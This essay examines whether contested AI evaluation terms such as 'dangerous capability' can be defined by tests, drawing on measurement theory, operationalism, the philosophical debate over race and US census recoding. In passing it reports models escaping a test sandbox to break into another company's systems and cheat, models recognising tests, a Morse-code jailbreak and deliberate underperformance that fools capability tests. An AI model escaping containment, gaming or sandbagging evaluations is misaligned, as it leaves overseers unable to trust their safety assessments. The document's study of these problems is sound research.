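# Can contested AI evaluation terms such as "dangerous capability" be defined by tests without losing their meaning?

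## How a disputed word becomes a score

A safety evaluation is one or more tests of whether an AI model could cause serious harm or tends to behave in harmful ways. AI companies, government institutes and outside groups run these evaluations, often before a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes their usual form in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as structured tests of what a model can do in some domain, followed by analysis of the results.

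Evaluation terms name what tests of AI models should measure. People disagree about what some of these terms mean, including "dangerous capability" and "deception". The disagreement matters more now that companies attach consequences to test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from an organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a company commits to stronger safeguards. What counts as a dangerous capability can therefore affect whether a model goes on sale, and with what protections.

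### Where "dangerous capability" came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, did much to popularize the term "dangerous capability". The phrase was already in use. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants of a February 2023 workshop on "dangerous capabilities evaluations", and a team called ARC Evals had by then tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to spread copies of themselves. The paper proposed extending model evaluation, which then dealt with matters such as bias and toxicity, to extreme harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

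Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. They called the list non-exhaustive and gave no rule for what belongs on it. Most of these capabilities help someone exert influence or threaten security, and a few would help an AI system escape human oversight. They left out general skills such as browsing the internet, though they granted that these might also be relevant. Instead of a definition, they offered the heuristic that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

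The term soon appeared in proposals for regulation. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) urged developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training. Mary Phuong, one of Shevlane's co-authors, was lead author of a further paper on such evaluations in 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites her paper and Shevlane's for the claim that assessing certain hazards requires drawing out potentially dangerous capabilities and testing them. Unlike Shevlane's 2023 list, its list includes radiological and nuclear knowledge but not political strategy or long-horizon planning.

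From the start, Shevlane and colleagues paired dangerous capabilities with propensities. A capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do it, while a propensity is what the model tends to do in given circumstances. Evaluators test for capabilities through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to try to bring out the model's best performance. They test for propensities by watching what the model does across many settings, ideally including some where misbehaviour would be rewarded.

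"Deception" can refer to a skill or to conduct. In the 2023 list it is a skill: constructing believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect a person, and keeping track of what to withhold. In ordinary speech, calling someone deceptive is usually a complaint about their conduct. A good actor may have all of the skill and seldom lie. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that a demonstration that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that judging how likely a capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it.

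Neither property implies the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without having any goals of its own. But a test meant to measure a capability can also produce evidence of a propensity. CSIS recounts how OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity capability had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat.

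### Four levels between a word and a number

Social scientists have for decades measured concepts whose definitions are disputed, such as democracy and ideology. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating AI is the same kind of task. They adapt a four-level scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001) and illustrate every level with the same example, text that demeans social groups.

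The top level is the background concept, the broad and often disputed set of meanings people attach to a term. Suppose a company wants to know how much demeaning text its chatbot produces. At this level, "demeaning text" covers every social group and every account of what it means to demean one, including conflicting accounts.

Before building any test, the evaluators pick one explicit definition from that set, called the systematised concept. It might cover women, people over forty and people with disabilities. Then they look for observable signs. Research in sociolinguistics and neighbouring fields suggests patterns of language such as equating a group with an animal, an inanimate object or a disease. Finally, they state how to combine the signs. Here, each occurrence of a pattern counts as one, and the total is the amount of demeaning text in a reply.

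Researchers build the measuring instrument only at the third level. It consists of the people or programs that will look for the patterns, the guidelines they follow and the procedure for adding up what they find. Operationalising a concept means making these choices. Choosing who looks for the patterns, for example, involves trade-offs. Sociolinguists know the patterns best, members of the three groups bring experience that the linguists may lack, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) cost the least but may need more training. An automatic classifier that detects the same patterns would be a different instrument for the same systematised concept.

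The fourth level consists of the measurements. For example, a reply that compares older employees to worn-out machines in one sentence and to cattle in the next gets a score of two.

Keeping the levels apart helps identify what a complaint is about. Someone who objects that the list of patterns leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", is disputing the definition, and better annotators will not settle that dispute. If an auditor instead finds a bug that drops one pattern from the total, the instrument needs repair but the definition can stay as it is. Wallach and colleagues add that people who could never read a scoring script can still take part in debating a written definition.

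Machine-learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both come with a general description of what a stereotype is, but no explanation of how stereotyping shows up in observable text, so the crowdworkers they relied on had to use their own ideas of what counts. One worker might count a factually true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another might not, and the score combines both judgements.

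Sometimes a choice that looks technical defines the disputed word. Researchers who measure how much a model "regurgitates" its training data must decide how long a matching passage has to be, such as thirty or fifty tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and whether a translation counts as a near-verbatim copy. Each decision changes the result, which bears on disputes about copyright and privacy.

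Researchers use "hallucination" even less consistently. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, found that it is used for nonsensical output, factual errors, content absent from the input and content absent from the training data. If a model summarises a news article and adds a correct date that the article did not give, it has hallucinated if the word means content absent from the input, but not if it means factual error. Two laboratories could therefore publish very different hallucination rates for the same model without either having made a mistake.

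The 2023 list of dangerous capabilities by Shevlane and colleagues includes "weapons acquisition", which covers gaining access to existing weapons, giving actionable instructions for assembling a bioweapon, and making scientific discoveries that open the way to new weapons. One evaluator might write a virology quiz and another might set a long research task, and both could report a score for weapons acquisition. If the scores disagreed, nobody could tell whether one of the tests was faulty or the two measured different things, or whether either test was any good. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of hate speech, which can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing, and a classifier may detect one well and the other badly.

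### Letting the test define the word

One drastic way to end such disputes is to declare that the term means whatever the test measures. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed something close to this for all of science in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, which philosophers call operationalism, the length of a house is what someone gets by laying a measuring rod along it, end over end, and counting.

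Bridgman had two reasons for defining concepts by the operations used to measure them. He worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge failed, so he had to keep devising new ones and asking what they measured. He had also learned from Einstein's work on relativity. Physicists had talked for centuries about two distant events happening "at the same time" without saying how anyone would check, and Einstein showed that the answer depends on the observer's motion. Bridgman thought physicists would have been ready for this discovery if they had first asked how to check.

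Defining "dangerous capability" as just a score above some mark on a named test is appealing in AI evaluation because everyone can then agree on which models have it.

If a concept is defined by the test used to measure it, two different tests can never measure the same thing. Bridgman accepted this. Measuring a field with a rod and measuring the distance to the moon by timing light are different operations, so strictly they give two concepts and should have two names. He allowed a single name for convenience, provided that the methods gave the same figures wherever both could apply. But according to G. Schlesinger's *Operationalism* (1967), the philosopher L. J. Russell objected as early as 1928 that scientists call some operations better than others, and can do so only by reference to something beyond the operations. For example, a mercury thermometer depends on the expansion of a liquid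 and a platinum-wire thermometer on electrical resistance. A physicist who calls one of them more accurate is assuming that both measure the same temperature. If each instrument defined its own concept, they would measure different things, and neither could be more accurate than the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes a related difficulty, which it credits to Donald Gillies. If a test defines its concept, the test is automatically valid, and no one can meaningfully ask whether it is a good test. This would be a strange result for safety evaluations. A critic could not sensibly call a test of dangerous capability too easy, and a company that replaced an outdated test with a harder one would be measuring a different concept.

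A case from pottery, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how people can criticise a measure without having a better one. In the eighteenth century Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to melt glass thermometers. He noticed that clay shrinks at great heat and built a scale on the shrinkage. Converted to Fahrenheit, it put his air-furnace at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell found some of Wedgwood's figures absurd. Anyone who had worked with silver knew that it melts very soon after it turns bright red, and the extra fuel and draught needed to melt it could not justify the enormous gap the scale put between the two points. People already connected the word "temperature" with fuel, fire and melting, and those connections were enough to count against the instrument.

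Despite this objection, Bridgman was right that a shared name is no evidence of a shared property. People who build two tests of "deception" should give some evidence that both measure the same property. By 1938 Bridgman had conceded that his formula went too far when taken out of context. Later psychologists kept using operational definitions provisionally, to settle what would count as evidence of hunger or anxiety, without assuming that the definitions captured the terms' full meaning.

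Those psychologists used the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score supports claims about a construct, the attribute that testers want to measure. A test that defined its construct would have this validity automatically, but any other test needs evidence for it. A test can give consistent scores and still lack construct validity, as a bathroom scale would if it were used to measure height. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence: whether the tasks cover the relevant content, whether scores correlate with scores for related attributes but not with scores for distinct ones, and whether they predict behaviour outside the test. Theorists disagree about what validity is, but most of this evidence is useful on any account.

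Safety evaluations have so far provided weak evidence about the properties they are meant to measure. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the team independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the property's full scope and whether its findings would carry over to real use. No study did well enough to support a firm judgement that a model had the property in question. One supported a firm judgement that a model lacked situational awareness. The ratings concern the quality of the evidence, so they don't show that the risk is small. The models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The ratings also depend on judgement. With stricter scoring,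 the overall verdict on situational awareness became "highly implausible", and with more generous scoring it could have become "weakly plausible".

### Three ways to lose the meaning

If a term covers more than any test of it measures, defining it by a test can lose some of its meaning. This loss can take three forms, which need different remedies.

A test may miss cases that the term covered. Measurement specialists call this construct underrepresentation, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds the same threat in trials of how much AI helps people. In capability tests, the usual cause is weak elicitation. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. People discovered only after another system's release that it gave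 bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Tests can also miss capabilities because models recognize them as tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. For these reasons, a finding that a model can do something harmful is much easier to trust than a finding that it cannot. The 2026 Singapore Consensus accepts that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

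The opposite fault, called construct-irrelevant variance, is to count cases that the term does not cover. A classifier for demeaning text may flag replies that are merely rude. Scores on some tests of mathematical reasoning rise and fall with how often particular numbers occur in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. In tests of situational awareness, Uuk and colleagues could not separate a model's knowledge of itself from its memory of text about similar models. When a test has this fault, high scores are the ones to distrust, and more elicitation does not help because it may raise the irrelevant part of the score along with the rest.

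People also draw conclusions from the word itself. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of a system that scores well on a mathematics benchmark. Someone could report that it solves linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The second claim needs much more support, though the score is the same. The term "dangerous capability" invites similar conclusions. Readers may infer that a model with such a capability will use it, which is a claim about propensity, or that a model is safe to release because evaluators found none. In 2025, by contrast, several companies kept their claims close to what their tests supported. According to Bengio and colleagues, they added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons, but they did not say that the models could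 give such help.

This last kind of loss can occur even when a test sorts every case correctly, and trying to fix the other two may cause it. If evaluators defined "dangerous capability" as a pass mark on a virology quiz, the quiz would identify exactly the cases that fit the new definition. But a minister who read the result would still take it to be about weapons.

When a term is open to all three, evaluators can drop it and report narrower findings under plainer names. They can keep it, disputed meaning included, and treat each test as partial evidence. Or they can redefine it as something that tests can measure and that still serves the purpose people wanted the word for. Philosophers have argued for decades over much the same choice about the concept of race.

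## Dropping, keeping or reconstructing a category: the debate about race

In the early 2000s California rejected the Racial Privacy Initiative, a proposal to stop public agencies from classifying people by race. By then philosophers were arguing about the broader question of whether people should keep using the word "race" and continue the practices that depend on it. Eliminativism is the view that people should drop a flawed concept, while conservationism holds that they should keep a contested one as it is.

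Both camps accept that humans do not come in a few biological types, each with its own character and talents. They also accept that how others classify a person can affect that person's schooling, health and dealings with the police. They disagree about whether, given these facts, the word "race" refers to anything.

### The argument that there are no races

K. Anthony Appiah, in *Race, Culture, Identity*, a pair of lectures from 1994, gave one of the best-known arguments against the existence of races. Joshua Glasgow (2006), in *A Third Way in the Race Debate*, reduces the eliminativist case to steps like these:

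1. If our racial categories have no interesting basis in biology, race is an illusion.
2. They have no interesting basis in biology.
3. So race is an illusion.
4. If race is an illusion, we should remove racial terms from public discourse.
5. So we should remove them.

The claim about biology has the most evidence behind it. Appiah takes Thomas Jefferson as representative of the older view. Jefferson argued that free Black and white Americans could not live under one government, and in doing so he treated skin colour, sweat, courage, poetry and the ability to follow Euclid as though they had a common source. Genetics does not support this. Most traits are inherited independently of one another, so the genes that affect skin colour predict little about the rest. According to figures that Appiah quotes from a science magazine, two people picked at random differ in about 0.2 percent of their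 genetic material. About 85 percent of that variation occurs within any local population, and only 6 percent lies between races.

But many real things have no basis in biology, so the first step needs a defence. Appiah's defence depends on what "race" means, and he tries two accounts of meaning. On one account, a word's meaning lies in what people believe about the thing it names. From Jefferson to the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold, educated people used "race" for groups whose inner nature explained both their looks and their abilities, and no such groups exist.

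On the other account, a word refers to whatever best explains how people came to use it, even if they were badly wrong about it. Humphry Davy knew nothing of protons, but his word "acid" still referred to what chemists now call acids, which are roughly substances that give up protons. When early physiologists wrote of "animal spirits" in the nerves, the term referred to nothing, because nothing in the nerves behaves much as they thought the spirits did. Appiah looks for something that "race" might have referred to all along, as "acid" did. Some populations, perhaps including the Amish, breed mostly among themselves, but no large social group in America does. People can also be grouped by similar skin, hair and features, but biologists have little use for such groups, and many Americans of mixed descent fit none of them.

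Appiah took his evidence from intellectual and political elites because, he argues, ordinary speakers in the nineteenth century came to treat "race" as a scientific term and left its exact meaning to experts.

Appiah's own conclusion is milder than the five steps suggest. To explain how people act in a society that believes in witches, one has to understand what they mean by "witch", and he thinks the same is true of "race". He also thinks racial identities are real, because people may plan their lives with the labels others give them in mind. But he worries such identities can become rules for how a person ought to behave, and he hopes people will eventually move beyond the present ones.

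### Real without being biological

Conservationists can accept everything Appiah reports about genes and still deny that it makes race an illusion. On this view, races are social kinds, which exist because of how people treat one another and organise their affairs. Professors and Supreme Court justices are social kinds too, and they exist even though a biologist could not identify them by examining their bodies. The idea goes back to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote in 1940 that the kinship among Black people lay in a shared "social heritage of slavery; the discrimination and insult", and that colour mattered to it only as a "badge".

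Paul Taylor (2000), in *Appiah's Uncompleted Argument*, defends Du Bois along these lines. He also complains that Appiah's worries about race are largely moral, while the argument Appiah relies on is about what exists. Taylor argues that if there is a sensible way to say that races exist, people will have to debate directly whether appealing to race is wise or permissible.

Appiah accepts social kinds in general, since he counts racial identities among them. His dispute with Taylor began over whether race exists, but it is now about whether the word "race" can refer to a social kind or has to refer to a biological one. Appiah cites Jefferson and Arnold for the biological meaning, while Taylor cites Du Bois and the philosopher Alain Locke, who were also experts and thought of race as social.

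### Glasgow's three constraints

Glasgow thinks this history supports neither side, because the experts as a group used the word for biological kinds, for social kinds and for mixtures of the two. He would rather ask what ordinary speakers mean, since the debate is about whether to drop or keep their way of talking. He believes that they, too, mean something both biological and social. They sort people partly by skin colour and other bodily features.

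This matters because his first constraint requires a theory of whether races exist to fit the best account of what "race" means. If the ordinary meaning is partly biological, the view that races are wholly social violates that constraint. Appiah's view, as he states it, violates it too, but he can easily repair it by saying that "race" is supposed to name something both biological and social, and that no such thing exists because the biological part is missing.

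Glasgow's next constraint favours the conservationists. It is a presumption for keeping whatever racial talk justice, well-being and morality require. His example of justice is a Black community in California's San Joaquin Valley which, he says, had long been denied its share of public money for relieving poverty. A preschool programme for that community might be a fair remedy, but officials could not direct one there if they had no way to talk about Black communities. As for well-being, solidarity can protect people's self-esteem under oppression, and knowing how others see you helps you predict what will happen to you, such as whether a taxi will stop. Morality comes in because, other things being equal, we should identify people as they wish. (Other things are not always equal. A convicted fraudster has no claim to be called law-abiding.)

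Eliminativism violates this constraint. Glasgow argues that Appiah's racial identities do not solve this problem, because a programme like the one in California is aimed at a group, and because Appiah would eventually give up the identities too.

Glasgow weighs these benefits against four drawbacks: labels mislead, identities become too demanding, racial categories keep people apart, and racial talk can support racism. He replies that people can reduce each drawback by using the categories more carefully. His reply is weakest on racism, because even if racial talk need not serve racist ends, we would need research to find out how often it does.

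He takes a fifth problem more seriously and makes it his last constraint, a presumption against talk that encourages false beliefs. If "race" implies a biological division that does not exist, then people who use the word help to spread a mistake. Taylor's side thought it met this constraint because it says only that races are social, but it doesn't if listeners still hear something biological in the word. Conservationism therefore breaks both this constraint and the one about meaning. Eliminativism breaks the one about needed talk, because justice seems to require racial categories.

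### Changing the word

Glasgow argues for reconstructionism, the view that people should keep using the flawed concept but revise its meaning to fit something real. He disputes the fourth step of the eliminativist argument, which says that if race is an illusion we should drop the word. Both camps had assumed that the meaning of "race" settles whether races exist, and that this settles what to do about the word. Glasgow points out that with social kinds, people can reason in the other direction. Basketball has fouls because they improve the game. If they made it worse, players would abolish them or change the rule, just as the three-point basket was added to the game. Similarly, if justice requires racial categories, people have a reason to revise the meaning of "race" so that it names groups that exist.

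He sketches one way of doing this, in which a race would consist of people with similar racial identities. These identities come partly from how people see themselves and partly from how others classify them. An infant's racial identity might come only from how others classify the infant.

Reconstructionists agree with Appiah that there are no races in the sense in which people now use the word. A philosopher can't change this by publishing a new definition, because ordinary usage has to change. Glasgow thinks ordinary usage can change, and cites as evidence the decline of the once widespread belief in a natural hierarchy of races. Once speakers use "race" for purely social groups, races will be real and his view will be the same as the conservationists'.

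In principle, this meets all three constraints. It starts from what the word means now, keeps the groups and identities that justice and morality require, and drops the false biology. But while usage is changing, listeners will often understand the revised word in its old sense, and they may come away with the old false belief.

An obvious objection is that people who revised the word this much would no longer be talking about race. Glasgow has two replies. First, educated opinion has already moved from the belief that race fixes a person's mind and morals to a much less biological view, and people were talking about race throughout, so he says that their conception changed while the concept stayed the same. Second, the revised word would pick out roughly the same groups as before. It remains an open question whether such replies are good enough for redefinitions in general.

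A critic might still ask why anyone should repair a word with such a history when a new one would do. In 2002, Lawrence Blum proposed that people stop talking about races and talk instead about "racialized groups", meaning groups that others have wrongly treated as races. Glasgow calls this substitutionism, which means replacing a flawed concept with a nearby one under another name. It meets the need for justice fairly well, since the preschool programme could go to a community that others have racialized as Black. However, the meaning has to change along with the word, because no eliminativist would be satisfied if people replaced "race" with "shmace" and meant the same thing by it.

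Blum thinks "race" is beyond repair because it implies inherent differences and a ranking of human worth. Glasgow thinks the word has lost much of that meaning, but admits that both of them are relying on intuitions about how people talk. He also prefers to reconstruct the category because, as Linda Martín Alcoff suggests, it may be easier to let a familiar word evolve than to abolish it first. He adds that under Blum's proposal, people who care about being Black would have to think of themselves as members of a wrongly racialized group. This could damage their sense of who they are, and they would not be identified as they wish. Blum answers that solidarity based on race has no foundation if there are no races. Glasgow responds that this assumes races cannot be made real.

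Much of this depends on what ordinary speakers mean by "race", which Glasgow judges by what he calls armchair reflection. His later book, *A Theory of Race* (2009), discusses survey evidence, but Sally Haslanger's *Exploring Race in Life, in Speech, and in Philosophy* (2009) describes that evidence as inconclusive. If most speakers already use the word for social groups, the conservationists meet all three constraints and no reconstruction is needed.

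### What do we want the concept for?

Haslanger herself starts from a different question, asking what purpose the concept of race should serve and which concept would serve it best. *Gender and Race* (Haslanger, 2000) distinguishes this from two other questions people may have in mind when they ask what race is. They may want to know what our concept of race contains, or what kind of thing, if any, we have been tracking when we talk about race. Haslanger's purpose is to fight injustice, so she wants a concept that helps people identify and explain lasting inequalities between people of different "colors".

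Her definition has three conditions. A group is a race in a given setting if:

- people there observe or imagine that its members have certain bodily features, and take these as evidence of ancestry in a particular region;
- the prevailing ideas in that setting mark people with those features as suited to a social position that is in fact subordinate or privileged;
- this plays a part in their being subordinate or privileged.

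On this definition, white Americans are a race because of their privileges. Italian, German and Irish Americans were once races but no longer are, though they could become races again. A group with shared ancestry but no place in a hierarchy is an ethnic group. If racial hierarchy ended, there would be no races.

One objection is that people do not use the word this way. Someone who hopes for a country where Black and white people are equals does not usually mean a country without Black or white people. The definition also guarantees that every race is privileged or disadvantaged in some way, so anyone who wants to find out whether a group is disadvantaged needs another way to pick the group out. Haslanger would accept much of this. She says she is proposing a useful revision of the word, not reporting what people mean by it, and that other purposes may call for other definitions.

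In her 2009 comments on Glasgow's book, which calls the reconstructed groups "races*", Haslanger argues that he has lost sight of what needs explaining. American society is divided along racial lines today. On Glasgow's account, the groups on either side of those lines are not races, because they have no biological basis, and they are not races* either, because people have yet to bring races* into being. Haslanger therefore asks what these groups are.

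Haslanger compares "race" with "family". Many people, if asked, might say that a mother is biologically related to her children. Haslanger has adopted children, and it would be absurd to conclude that she is not a mother in the ordinary sense of the word. People can also talk about the same thing while holding very different beliefs about it. Those who thought water was an element were talking about the same stuff as those who know it is a compound. Likewise, she argues, people who wrongly believed that racial divisions came from God or biology were still talking about the divisions that exist.

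Glasgow had answered a version of this argument in 2006. He argued that speakers can leave the meaning of "water" to chemists because chemists agree about water. Experts on race, who include both Haslanger and Appiah, disagree, so deferring to them doesn't settle what "race" means. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on experts, but it doesn't tell us what today's racial groups are, and Haslanger has the better case on that question. For practical purposes, she and Glasgow are close, since both want "race" to name social groups and differ over whether that would be a change.

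Haslanger later adds an argument about causes in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race* (2019). If races do not exist, we must explain present inequalities by people's false beliefs about race. She finds this implausible, because correcting those beliefs would not undo the poverty left by centuries of legal and political wrongs.

Others have tried to narrow the dispute. Ron Mallon argued in 2006 that the two sides mostly agree about what exists and disagree mainly over theories of how words refer, which philosophers are unlikely to settle soon. He proposed setting those theories aside and weighing the harms and benefits of racial talk directly, such as its part in racism and its use in making up for past wrongs. In her essay, Haslanger sympathises but adds that laws and medical practices are at issue as well as talk. In 2017, Michael Hardimon offered a minimal definition of a race as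 a group that differs from others in its pattern of visible features, shares a common ancestry and comes from a distinct geographical region. The definition leaves out character and intelligence, so it avoids the worst false beliefs about race. In earlier work, Glasgow objected to such views on the grounds that human appearance varies gradually and does not fall into separate clusters.

### How a definition changes a count

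These definitions group people differently. In the United States, the traditional rule gave a child of parents of different races the lower-status race. In Hawaii, at least before it became a state, such a child belonged fully to both. In parts of Latin America, as Haslanger's essay notes, education and wealth could change the race others assigned to someone.

The method of recording race matters too. The US government relies mainly on what people say about themselves, while researchers on disease and population sometimes use birth certificates, death certificates or a doctor's judgement. A table headed "race" may therefore contain people's own answers, strangers' impressions or information from family trees, which are different things. Even a single method can give unstable results. Appiah cites a report that in a census survey of the early 1970s, 34 percent of people who took part in two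 consecutive years changed racial group between them.

The 2020 US census shows how much can depend on such choices. The Census Bureau's count of people of two or more races rose 276 percent, from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, according to the official highlights reproduced in Mixed Race Studies' *Race and ethnicity highlights*. Ventura and Flores, in *The "Rise" of Multiracials*, give the group's share of the population as 2.4 percent in 2000, 2.9 percent in 2010 and 10.2 percent in 2020.

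By 2020 the Bureau had changed its form, adding spaces where people who ticked "White" or "Black or African American" could write in more detail. With these and other changes, it collected more than 350 million detailed answers about race and ethnicity, six times as many as in 2010 (Census Bureau, 2023). It also changed how it coded them. Starr and Pao (2024) explain in *The Multiracial Complication* that an algorithm reclassified people as multiracial if they ticked a single race and then wrote in an origin that the algorithm did not recognise as belonging to that race. For example, a woman who ticked only "White" and wrote in the country her grandmother came from would be counted as multiracial if the algorithm assigned that country to another race.

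Starr and Pao call the resulting boom fictitious, and the timing supports them. The multiracial share was 3.4 percent the year before the census, according to Princeton SPIA's *Research Record*. Births can't triple a group's share in a year, and it is hard to believe that so many people changed how they saw themselves in that time. Some of the rise over the decade was probably real. A report in the Las Vegas Sun attributed the rise to a mixture of births, changing identities and the new design.

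The Census Bureau said in a statement carried by Newsday that better questions and tabulation had led to the increase in the count, and that millions more people had given multiple responses than in 2010. When it published the results, it had already said that these changes revealed a population "much more multiracial" than it had measured before.

Both sides agree that the new methods raised the count, but they disagree about what the new number measures. The Bureau presents it as a more accurate picture of how people identify themselves. Starr and Pao say it mixes identity with ancestry. In the terms Wallach and colleagues use for AI tests, this is a dispute about the systematised concept, and a more careful recount would not settle it. The written answers are useful for studying ancestry. But the Bureau said it wanted to measure identity, and the recoding is hard to defend for that purpose,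 since someone who ticks one box has already said how she identifies.

### Where evaluation terms are different

Terms such as "dangerous capability" are under similar pressures. They have a public meaning that no single test covers, companies and regulators need them for their policies, and readers may draw false conclusions from them. As with the census, if evaluators changed a scoring rule, the number of models counted as having a dangerous capability could triple without any change in the models.

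The comparison with race fails where it concerns how people relate to their own labels. Appiah draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that some kinds of people come into existence together with the categories for them. Hacking's example is the Parisian café waiter. A feudal serf could carry food to a table, but he could not choose to be a waiter of that sort, because nobody had the idea of one. Racial labels similarly help to produce the groups they name, because they affect how others treat someone and because people make plans and form loyalties around them.

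A model that can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software can do so whatever evaluators call the ability. The label may lead a company to retrain the model or restrict access to it, but the company's decisions then cause the change. Labels might influence a model's propensities more than its capabilities, since language models learn from what people write about AI.

Two of Glasgow's arguments against substitution do not apply to "dangerous capability", because nobody's sense of self depends on the phrase and no one has asked to be identified by it. Replacing it would therefore have fewer drawbacks than replacing "race". Alcoff's point still applies, because a familiar term that many policies already use may be easier to revise than to abolish.

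Reconstruction is harder for "capability" than for race in one respect. Glasgow's revised races would become real because people came to treat them as real, as fouls in basketball did. A company can similarly create a status such as "above the threshold" by writing it into a policy. But it cannot give a model an ability, or take one away, by adopting a definition, so any revised account of "capability" has to fit the facts about what the model can do.

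## When a model can be said to have a capability

A model may fail a test because it refuses to do something it can do, or pass only because the answers were in its training data. A test result alone therefore doesn't establish what a model can do, and evaluators need some account of how test performance relates to capability.

### Success when the model tries

Philosophers have long explained a person's ability to do something by saying that she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this idea to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their analysis, a model can do X if "trying" to do X would reliably lead it to succeed. The word is in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions.

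Their running example is a man named Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so he has to be reliable to count as having the skill. If he makes mistakes in a badly lit room, he may still have it. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish this underlying competence from performance. Even a perfect record might mislead, because Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be picking out the most battered ones, which in this collection happen to be the forgeries.

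Language models provide examples of each problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can fail a test about other people's false beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to different answers show the relevant competence. GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test causal reasoning. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the statements shared. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

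Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers implicitly credit a model with a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. This rule excludes lucky successes and allows for failures under bad conditions, but it still counts successes that come from memorised answers or shortcuts. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement about trying. A model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

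Evaluators test whether a model has a capability by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt had also told the model to answer 57 whatever the question, the answer would probably stay at 57 when the numbers changed. The model would then have been following an instruction, so its correct answer would not be evidence that it can add.

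On this account, an evaluator would ask a model many questions under several set-ups, discard every output that fails the test of whether the model is trying, and look at the rest. The model has the capability if there is at least one set-up in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, and lacks it otherwise.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves its abilities in place but makes it less likely to use them, so a clever prompt or a little further training can often undo the effect. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would therefore be reporting the model's propensity as its capability.

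The analysis has trouble with a model trained so successfully not to attempt a task that no prompt could get it to try. Most people would say that such a model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know this problem from human cases, such as someone who dances well except when she tries to, because trying makes her nervous. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a requirement that there be something the model is actually likely to do that would lead to success.

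The test for trying has another weakness, which matters more for safety. A model that always gives one more than the correct sum would pass as trying to add, because its answers change with the numbers and stay the same when the question is reworded. The evaluator would then record that it tries and fails, but a model that is wrong by exactly one every time can almost certainly add. A model that deliberately did badly on a test might behave like this. The definition can handle the case, because "adding, then adding one" explains the answers better than "adding" does, but only if the evaluator thinks of that explanation. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone cannot always show what an output is directed at, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

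### Dispositions and the trouble with averages

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat a capability as a disposition that comes in degrees, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if struck hard enough, and people can measure its fragility by finding how hard that is. Similarly, they would measure a capability by finding how a model's chance of success changes as the task becomes more demanding.

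The probability of a behaviour v, given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system, is p(v | π, θ). For a capability, the features that matter are the demands of the task. For a propensity, they are incentives, such as whether the user seems to be in urgent need or whether anyone seems to be watching.

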